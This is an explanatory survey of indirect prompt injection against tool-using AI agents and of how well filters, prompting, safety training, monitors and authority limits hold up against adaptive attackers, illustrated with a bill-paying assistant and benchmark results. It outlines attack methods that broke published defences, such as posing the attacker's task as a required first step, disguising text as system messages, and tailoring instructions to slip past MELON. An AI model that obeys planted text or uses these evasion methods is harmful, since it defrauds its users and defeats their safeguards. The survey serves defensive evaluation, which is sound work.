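# Do Security Mitigations Change What AI Agents Can Do, or Only What Attackers Find?

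## What can an attacker make an agent do, and what can a mitigation change?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as email, a browser or a payment system and reading what they return. People use agents to sort inboxes, book travel, write software and pay invoices. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, who therefore have some influence over what it does next. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a file to make an agent that reads it act against its user's wishes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the attack and showed it working on real products, including the chat feature of Microsoft's Bing search engine.

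Researchers and companies have since proposed dozens of mitigations, also called defences here. Some make a harmful action impossible for any attacker to trigger, while others only make the text that triggers it harder to find. Either kind can produce a low count of successful attacks.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user's assistant has four tools, which search her inbox, open attachments, send email and transfer money from her bank account. She asks it to pay the electricity bill that arrived this week.

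*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps, two of them optional. In the assistant, the loop runs roughly like this. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request go into the context, the running text the model reads at every turn. The model writes a tool call, which is a tool's name and its parameters. Here the call searches the inbox for "electricity". Ordinary software runs the call and appends the result to the context. The model reads the whole context again, opens the bill, finds an account number and an amount, and writes a call to the payment tool. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

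An agent is vulnerable because its instructions and the outside text it reads share one context. Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a visitor could type a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers prevented this with parameterised queries, which fix the command before the visitor's text arrives, so the database can never parse that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no place for such a barrier. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind.

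Developers label parts of the context with tags that mark a passage as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the way a model internally represents a passage. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then wrapped an entire conversation in user tags, the classifiers for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b still assigned an 85 percent probability of being reasoning to passages written in the style of the model's reasoning. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers showed the least role confusion to 70 percent where they showed the most. That is a correlation,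 but another test provided causal evidence. In an attack that forged the model's reasoning, rewording the forgery to remove its style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent. At least these models, then, had learned the boundary between instructions and data imperfectly, and nothing enforced it.

### What the attacker controls

People often disagree about whether a mitigation works because they assume different attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions now usual in this field. The attacker writes the content of at least one source that the agent will read, knows how the system and its defences work, and can adapt the attack to those defences. The attacker does not control the user's request, the model's weights or the code that enforces limits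 on the agent. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) likewise assumes that the attacker controls content but not code.

In the bill-paying example, that means a stranger can send the user an email with any subject and body, and attach a convincing invoice. But the mail service generates the sender field, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, and their threat model counts it as trusted data. The usual assumptions leave out users who paste a stranger's text into their own requests, which turns untrusted text into trusted text. They also leave out poisoned training data, which gives an attacker a route that doesn't pass through the inbox.

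The attacker may also have a role in the task. *MetaPI* (2026) distinguishes a bystander, whose content the agent merely comes across, from a participant, whose content the task relies on. A spammer whose email turns up in an inbox search is a bystander. The electricity company is a participant, and so, in effect, is anyone who has broken into its mail system. The agent can ignore the spam and still do its task, but it has to read the bill to get the amount.

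So whether an action is harmful depends on what the user asked for. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is summarising customer emails when one of them tells it to send out all the customer data. Obeying that email is a security failure. But if a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, obeying the recipe's instruction to set the oven to a certain temperature is part of the task, even though that instruction also comes from outside text. Likewise, the user wanted the agent to pay the account on the electricity bill, but the same transfer would be harmful if she had only asked for a summary of her inbox.

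### Skill, authority and tendency

Whether the assistant "can" send money to a thief depends on three things that are easy to run together.

Skill is whether the model could carry out the steps if it tried. A lack of skill can stop an attack, but this protection weakens as models improve. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 2024 models and found that the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weak models often bungled the attacker's task even after accepting it. OpenAI's GPT-4o never completed an attack that required it to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information, often managing only one of the two.

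Authority is what the system around the model can do, given the tools it holds, the data it can reach, and the calls the software will run. An assistant with no payment tool cannot pay anyone, whatever the model writes. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits authority with a rule of thumb that an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The bill-paying assistant has all three, so the rule would require a human to supervise it.

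A list of permitted tools describes an agent's authority only coarsely, because permission to use a payment tool doesn't specify which sums the agent may pay or to which accounts. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used kits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all of them restrict the available tools by default, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. An agent without such checks is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a failure of authorisation, in which text from an email leads the agent to use powers that only the user had the right to delegate.

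Tendency is how readily a model follows planted text when it has the skill and authority to act on it. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden call in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0 to 100 percent. These figures count only attempts, because the test set-up blocked any real transfer.

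### Reachable actions and the cost of finding them

A little notation keeps these apart. For a user task *u* and an attacker's text *x*, let *S*(*u*, *x*) be the set of actions that the whole system carries out, meaning the model together with any filters and enforcement code. A call that the model writes and the software refuses does not count. Let *H*(*u*) be the actions that would be harmful given that task, and *X* all the texts the attacker is able to plant. The reachable harmful actions are then

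*R*(*u*) = { *a* in *H*(*u*) : *a* is in *S*(*u*, *x*) for at least one *x* in *X* }.

An action is reachable if one text works, even if a million others fail. Search effort is a separate quantity: the attempts, skill, time or money an attacker needs to find a text that works. The share of texts that work is only a rough guide to search effort, because attackers do not pick texts at random.

A mitigation can shrink *R*(*u*), or it can leave *R*(*u*) unchanged and make a working *x* rarer. It can also shrink the set of useful actions, those the agent would have carried out without an attacker, and many mitigations do this along with one of the other two. When a mitigation removes one action from *R*(*u*) but leaves others, the attacker may switch to those, which is called displacement.

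Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same email may work on one run and fail on the next. If an action counts as reachable whenever some text produces it with any probability above zero, *R*(*u*) contains nearly everything the system's authority permits, because a model typically gives some minute probability to almost any output. No amount of training would shrink that set. A more practical definition sets a threshold, such as one run in a million. Training might then remove an action from the set, but nobody could confirm this by testing, since *X* is far too large to search. Under either definition, a firm guarantee has to come from the system's authority or from a proof that holds however the model behaves.

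*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives proofs of the second kind for leaks of private data. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. A computer-checked theorem shows that systems meet this standard if they permanently withdraw every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem applies when each injection amounts to a single call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It also assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives, and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. It does not cover hijacking without a leak, such as a fraudulent payment. Dongol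 also notes that a monitor that denies every call trivially passes the test, so usefulness has to be checked separately. For example, the bill-paying assistant has to read an email before it knows what to pay, so withdrawing the payment tool at that moment would prevent payment fraud but also stop it from paying the bill.

### One assistant, three mitigations

Suppose the attacker would accept any of three outcomes: a transfer to his account, a copy of the user's bank statement emailed to him, or, out of spite, an electricity payment ten times too large.

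A filter is a separate classifier that screens each email before the model reads it. For every text the filter catches, *S*(*u*, *x*) becomes harmless. The transfer to the thief leaves *R*(*u*) only if the filter catches every text that would have caused it, and David C warns that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack around a list of known bad phrases. A trained classifier does better than a list, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) still describes such systems as making attacks harder, because the attacker has to deceive two models at once, without guaranteeing protection. Attacks have also become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one from 2025 that read like routine office correspondence and worked in half of the test runs. Detecting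 a text like that is close to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Fraudulent bills are especially hard to filter because a genuine bill is also an email from outside that asks for money to go to a stated account. A filter strict enough to stop most frauds will probably stop some real bills as well, which is called over-defence.

Without the filter, the model could instead be trained to disregard instructions in its tools' output. Every email would then reach the model, and the payment tool would still pay whoever the model names, but the model would be less likely to obey an attacker's instructions. That can matter a great deal in practice. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the safety-trained model refuses. In the notation, a working *x* becomes rarer. Whether any remain is an empirical question, and the record of earlier defences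 against attackers who adapted to them is discouraging. The agent can lose little useful work if the model learns to tell the bill's amount, which it needs, from commands it should ignore.

The last option is a payee allow-list. A reference monitor, a small program outside the model, checks every payment call and refuses any account number that the user has not verified beforehand. Mellafe Zuvic describes a control of this type, which works only if no entry on the list ever came from the model's output. If that condition holds, planted text can change the account in the call that the model proposes but cannot change the list. The transfer to the thief is then outside *R*(*u*) for every *x*, even if the model follows every planted instruction.

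The other two outcomes are still possible. The allow-list does not cover the email tool, so the assistant can still email the bank statement to the attacker, and the inflated electricity payment goes to an approved payee. A cap on payment amounts would limit the overpayment, and a list of approved email recipients would stop the assistant from sending the statement to anyone else. Each restriction also blocks some legitimate work. For example, the assistant cannot pay a plumber's first invoice until the user has verified the account. If she relies on a forged invoice to verify it, the attacker gets the transfer by deceiving her instead of the model.

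### The families of mitigation

These three represent larger families. Filters, also known as guardrail models or detectors, screen text entering or leaving the agent. Prompting methods put markers around outside text, or repeat the user's request after each tool result, to keep the model on its task. Safety training teaches the model to prioritise the developer's and the user's instructions over anything that arrives through a tool. Confirmation requires a person to approve sensitive actions, which works as long as the person pays attention. Privilege separation splits the agent so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot authorise consequential actions. Reference monitors check each tool call against a policy before it runs. Information-flow control labels all data by origin and blocks actions that would use it in forbidden ways.

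Narisetty and colleagues mainly distinguish in-band defences, which work on the model or the text it reads, from out-of-band defences, which control actions from outside the model. Filters, prompting and training are in-band. This distinction corresponds fairly well to the difference between making attacks harder to find and limiting the actions an attacker can make the agent take, but an outside monitor with a loose policy rules out very few actions.

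### How AgentDojo measures attacks

Much of the evidence on all these families comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and data. A user task is an ordinary request. An injection task is an attacker's goal, which the benchmark plants as text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The security cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

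| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One of the banking tasks is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the injection tasks in that suite is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. After each run, fixed code checks the simulated bank to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker received money. The designers avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The benchmark also separates skill from tendency, in the terms used above, by running injection tasks as if they were honest user requests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection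 Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this gives a baseline for what the agent could achieve under the best conditions.

AgentDojo yields three measures:

- Clean utility (AgentDojo's own term is "benign utility") is the share of the user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task correctly and without adversarial side effects.
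- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Utility under attack and attack success rate need not add up to 100 percent, because an agent can fail its user without serving the attacker. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists leaderboard results for the same standard attack. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 69 percent for clean utility, 50 percent for utility under attack and 48 percent for attack success. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 89, 77 and 7 percent. When the maintainers ran GPT-4o through their own code, attack success was 31 percent instead of 48, so modest differences between papers may be partly due to software. The set of cases has also changed, and the Workspace suite now has 14 injection tasks, which brings the total above 900 cases.

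An attack success rate is based on the few texts that somebody tried, usually once each, so it is roughly a lower bound on what an attacker can make the agent do. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (CAISI, 2025) reports that success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11 to 81 percent when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for it. Repeated attempts raise such rates further. Debenedetti and colleagues partly account for this by sometimes counting a case as a successful attack if any attack in a collection works.

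The paper also tested a tool filter on GPT-4o, and the results show a difference between the floor and the reachable set. With this defence, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text, and locks the rest. Attack success fell to 7.5 percent. If an attack needs a locked tool, no wording will help the attacker. But in 17 percent of the cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also sufficient for the attacker's. Paying a bill, for example, requires the payment tool, which a thief would also use. In these cases the filter removes nothing the attacker needs, and the measured rate was below 17 percent only because the model tended to resist.

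## What happened to earlier defences when attackers adapted?

Designers have usually tested mitigations with static attacks, which are fixed texts not tailored to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text to get past the defence. Research on image classifiers produced the first long record of how much the results of the two can differ, and some of those researchers later ran the same kind of test on language models.

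### Image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker searches for one by first defining a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise it fastest. A strong attack takes hundreds or thousands of small steps in that direction.

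By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject the images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The weakest did not know that a detector existed, the second knew how it had been trained but did not have the trained detector, and the strongest knew everything about it. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the weakest attacker. Against the strongest, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

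One detector caught 98.5 percent of adversarial handwritten digits from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only 10 percent. An attacker who trained a substitute detector on separate data, without seeing the real one, still succeeded 98 percent of the time.

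Another detector could identify adversarial images of digits because existing attacks happened to disturb the border pixels, which are almost always blank in that dataset. The statistical signature it used had seemed common to adversarial images in general, but it disappeared on colour photographs.

The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged images on which the answers then varied. The first attack designed to evade it failed, with 60 percent of the images still detected. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and this worked 98 percent of the time. On photographs, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, although it made the attack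 harder without preventing it.

A defence can also make gradient search fail by making the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Some put a clean-up step with no usable derivative in front of the classifier. Because this step barely changes the image, the attack ran it normally to get the system's output but treated it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting direction was slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Under attack, six of the seven defences, taken alone, had accuracy between 0 and 9 percent. The other kept 55 percent accuracy on handwritten digits.

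Hiding a model's gradient makes the perturbations that fool it harder to find but does not remove them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) makes this point and adds that it is "nontrivial" to tell a more robust network from one that is merely harder to attack. Athalye and colleagues described some warning signs of hidden gradients. For example, if random guessing finds adversarial images where gradient search finds none, the search missed images that exist.

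Designers then began to run adaptive tests of their own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen recent defences they selected, and most were no more robust than an undefended model. They reported every defence they had initially chosen, so they did not leave out any that held. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, whose designers had often reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded only that the original tests had not supported the ideas behind the defences, not that the ideas were worthless.

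One approach partly survived. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on adversarial images that an attack generated afresh during training. They began by fixing a set Δ of permitted changes, for instance all those that shift no colour value by more than a few percent. They then looked for model weights θ that minimise

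E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>δ in Δ</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. If the loss is small for every δ in Δ, no permitted change can fool the model, however long the attacker searches. In practice the inner search is approximate and the loss never gets that small. The 2017 model kept 46 percent accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Athalye and colleagues attacked it the following year, measured 47 percent, and did not dispute its claims.

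The best figure has since reached 75 percent. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. Under the same threat model, adversarial training lowered this accuracy by an average of 7.6 points compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture.

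Even 75 percent accuracy gives limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Nicholas Carlini said that an attacker facing a defence with 70 percent accuracy can try four times and will probably succeed once. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 percent.

The protection also depends on the choice of Δ. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly with model size and does not protect against kinds of change the model was not trained on. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, but the proof usually covers only the smallest of the changes that a person would not notice.

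Δ is hard to specify for an agent because a planted email can contain any text, and two emails that differ by a single digit can name different bank accounts.

### Which fixes worked in ordinary software?

Ordinary software has some better precedents. In SQL injection, cross-site scripting and many attacks on memory, a program treats an attacker's data as instructions. David C argues that the right mitigations enforce the missing separation between data and instructions. Some do so more completely than others.

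Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection wherever they are used properly, but the attacks took a long time to become rare. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, the attacks peaked around 2010, and websites became much safer only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults.

Cross-site scripting is similar. An attacker posts a comment containing a script, and other visitors' browsers run it. With output encoding, the site converts characters with a special meaning, such as angle brackets, into codes that the browser displays as plain text. This prevents the attack wherever programmers apply the right encoding. But a site that lets users format their comments cannot encode everything. It has to allow some tags and filter out the dangerous ones, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed such filters.

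Memory corruption has been harder to eliminate. In a buffer overflow, the attacker supplies more input than the program has room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory that controls what the program does next. Operating systems started marking data areas as non-executable so that the processor would not run code planted there. Attackers responded by chaining fragments of the program's own code, a clear case of displacement. Systems also started loading programs at random addresses, which attackers could get around if another bug leaked an address. Both measures made attacks harder but did not eliminate memory corruption vulnerabilities.

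David C presents Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which checks memory tags in hardware, as a fix for the root problem. That seems overstated, since the tags are only four bits long and a bad pointer will sometimes have the right one by chance. Programming languages that check memory accesses come closer to removing the problem, at least for code that does not bypass those checks.

Parameterised queries are possible because SQL has a formal grammar. A language model has no separate parsing stage. David C describes current mitigations as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risks designers can reduce but not eliminate.

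Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave part of the problem unsolved. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret a bill to pay it, and the bill has to influence the payment. A parameterised query also doesn't check whether a value is true, so it would accept a thief's account number. For an agent, the closest equivalent to a parameterised query is to fix the sequence of actions before the model reads outside text, which is possible only when the sequence does not depend on that text.

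### Eight agent defences against an attacker with full access

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues brought the image attackers' methods to agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences and bypassed all of them. Three were detectors: a trained classifier, a language model that answers yes or no, and a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. Four changed the model's input by adding a warning, putting delimiters around tool results, repeating the user's request, or paraphrasing the outside text. The last was fine-tuning on examples of failed attacks.

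Zhan and colleagues used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark to test agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker wanted a directly harmful action, such as a payment, in half of the cases and wanted to steal data in the rest. The researchers tried only six of the defences on the Llama agent, whose format already separated tool results from the rest of the context.

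They gave the attacker full access to the models, including their weights, which made gradients available. To each planted instruction *x* they added a string *s*, chosen to minimise

*L*<sub>attack</sub> = −log *P*(*target* | a prompt containing *x* and *s*),

where *target* is the beginning of a call to the attacker's tool. Pixels can change by tiny amounts but words cannot, so the algorithm uses the gradient to suggest which fragments of the string to swap, and then tests the swaps. Where there was a trained detector or a yes-or-no model, the string also had to make the detector answer "safe". When the agent and the detector split text into fragments in the same way, the attack minimised a weighted sum,

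α*L*<sub>attack</sub> + (1 − α)*L*<sub>detect</sub>.

Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors with the same idea, by attacking the classifier and the detector together.

Without any defence or added string, the planted instructions worked in 56 percent of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9 percent on the Llama agent. Most of the defences lowered Vicuna's figure, and fine-tuning lowered it to 12 percent. When attackers added strings adapted to each defence, the attacks worked in more than 50 percent of cases against every defence on both agents. The trained classifier flagged 61 percent of the original attacks, but only 1 percent of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10 percent on Llama. Adapting to the particular defence mattered a good deal. Against the paraphraser on Llama, strings optimised without it in mind worked in 8 percent of cases, while strings trained to survive it worked in 54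 percent.

Harmful calls remained reachable under each defence in these results, but the defences may still have helped. The 56 and 9 percent baselines come from plain instructions, and a fair comparison would also need an optimised attack on the undefended agent. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and did not measure its effect on ordinary work. Attackers also rarely have the weights of the model behind a commercial assistant.

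### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) relied much less on access to weights. The group included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper covered twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output from the model.

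All the attackers repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and revised the promising attempts. They differed in how they produced new texts.

- The gradient attack used the method of swapping fragments described above. Nasr and colleagues considered it unreliable for text and used it only against RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attack used a language model without safety training. It proposed a text, received the defended system's output and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per case, training adjusted the attacking model towards whatever had scored well. The model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
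- The search attack asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, eight candidates at a time. A separate model rated each result from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 queries to the target.
- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. After submitting a text, participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

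Three of the twelve defences work through prompting. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, depending on the model, while the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. The third, RPO, adds an optimised prompt to block jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning defeated it in 98 percent of cases, and the gradient attack did so in 96 percent.

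A common trick was to present the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does nothing to counter this. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the prompting defences. This suggests that the defences didn't close off any route, since attackers would then have had to change their approach.

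Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack raised it to 96 percent. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ, although with StruQ the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Most of the attacks on StruQ were disguised as system messages, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured inside models.

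Nasr and colleagues compare these three failures with those of image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks. Mądry and colleagues had made progress by generating new attacks throughout training, so other kinds of safety training might still work.

The four filters were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded in 71 percent of cases against PIGuard and at least 90 percent against each of the others. Many of the successful texts read like routine office procedure, so a filter that caught them would also flag more harmless text.

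The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system treats the text as an injection. The reinforcement-learning attack found texts that replaced the user's task but still allowed the model to repeat the key. One such text redefined a request to judge a message's sentiment as a request to judge whether it was spam. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

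MELON, a defence from a 2025 paper with "provable defense" in its title, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from text in the tool results, so MELON flags it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time even when the attacking model had no description of MELON, because some texts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the first run. When given a description, the attacking model soon wrote instructions that applied only if the task was not a summary, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

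Seven of the defences went through the same AgentDojo tests on the same models, so their numbers are easier to compare. The attack figures come from 80 cases in the Slack, Travel and Workspace suites, while the clean utility figures come from the whole benchmark. A median of 13 means half of the successful searches needed 13 queries or fewer.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: clean utility | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search attack success | Median queries |
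|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

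The paper is best known for reporting attack success rates near zero in the original evaluations and above 90 percent under adaptive attack. The contrast is smaller on Gemini, where five of the seven defences still let the static attack succeed in 15 to 28 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent with no defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, with or without a defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly on a static test. But the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases on the undefended model.

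Human participants, taken together, did better still. At least one succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that both the competition and the search attack covered, while the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of them within its 800 queries. This compares many people with a single run of the search attack, whose results varied a lot from run to run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search attack.

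### What the results imply about reach and cost

Every successful attack in these studies shows that a harmful action was in *R*(*u*), the reachable set for the user's task, regardless of the attacker's budget or feedback. The large budgets therefore don't undermine the main finding that these defences left the harmful action reachable in most of the cases tested.

The search failed against PIGuard in 29 percent of cases on Gemini, which might mean that no working text exists or that 800 queries were too few. The human results support the second explanation, since people succeeded in every shared scenario, including those where the search had failed. But participants did not attempt all 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues also left out AgentDojo's banking suite, which they thought less realistic for current agents, so their figures do not directly cover the bill-paying assistant.

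They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, such as AgentDojo's tool filter and a system called CaMeL. In most of the selected scenarios, the attack was bound to fail against these defences. The twelve defences that failed all try to influence the model or screen its inputs and outputs, so their failure is not evidence against limiting the agent's authority, which Narisetty and colleagues have since tested separately.

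As Nasr and colleagues say, the results also don't rank the twelve defences, because the attackers and the criteria for success differed. Success against StruQ meant getting the model to print a phrase, and success against Data Sentinel was measured by accuracy on a substituted task. On AgentDojo, an attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's goal, whether or not it also finished the user's.

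There is less evidence on how much harder the defences made attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences could be broken, not how hard it was, and they argue that a defence a cluster of GPUs can overcome in a day should not count as secure. Still, their query counts suggest a modest effect. The median number of queries rose from 13 with no defence to at most 46 on Gemini, and from 58 to at most 110 on GPT-5 Mini, where two defences lowered it. Switching from undefended Gemini to undefended GPT-5 Mini raised the median more than adding any of the defences to Gemini did.

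These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the effort an attack takes. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting and PIGuard cut the share of successful searches from 75 percent to just under half, which would matter to an attacker with a fixed budget. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would also overcome this drop, for example by running several searches in parallel.

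The competition also recorded how often individual submissions worked, with and without each defence. MELON cut the rate from 11.1 to 0.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, but the rate for GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting went from 1.9 to 2.4 percent. With PromptGuard in place, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent. The filter probably didn't help attackers that much. More likely, different people entered the two challenges, or the entrants had practised by the time they faced PromptGuard. Each comparison also rests on a single pair of tasks, so these rates are weak evidence of how much effort a defence adds for attackers in general.

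A real attacker would often have less information than the attackers in these tests. The search attack received the filters' confidence scores, and the human participants could read the agent's reasoning. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant may see no response. The search also tailored each text to one user request, which an outsider usually cannot know in advance. Repeated attempts may also expose the attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the text.

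An attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on a private copy, where the target's owner sees none of the failed attempts. Carlini and Wagner's attackers succeeded 98 percent of the time after practising on a substitute for the real detector. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues report how often an attack text tested on one copy of an agent works on another copy with a different inbox and user request.

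## What do input filters and guardrail models change?

Filters can screen the text that enters an agent or the text its model writes, but most of the evidence on prompt injection concerns incoming text.

### How a filter decides

PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are three of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. All three adapt DeBERTa, a small language model that labels text instead of writing it. Their makers trained them on examples of attacks and harmless text. In one common set-up, software splits a tool's output into sentences, and the classifier scores each sentence for how much it resembles an injection. The software deletes any sentence whose score reaches a threshold and passes the rest to the agent. A stricter set-up discards the whole output, such as an email, or halts the agent.

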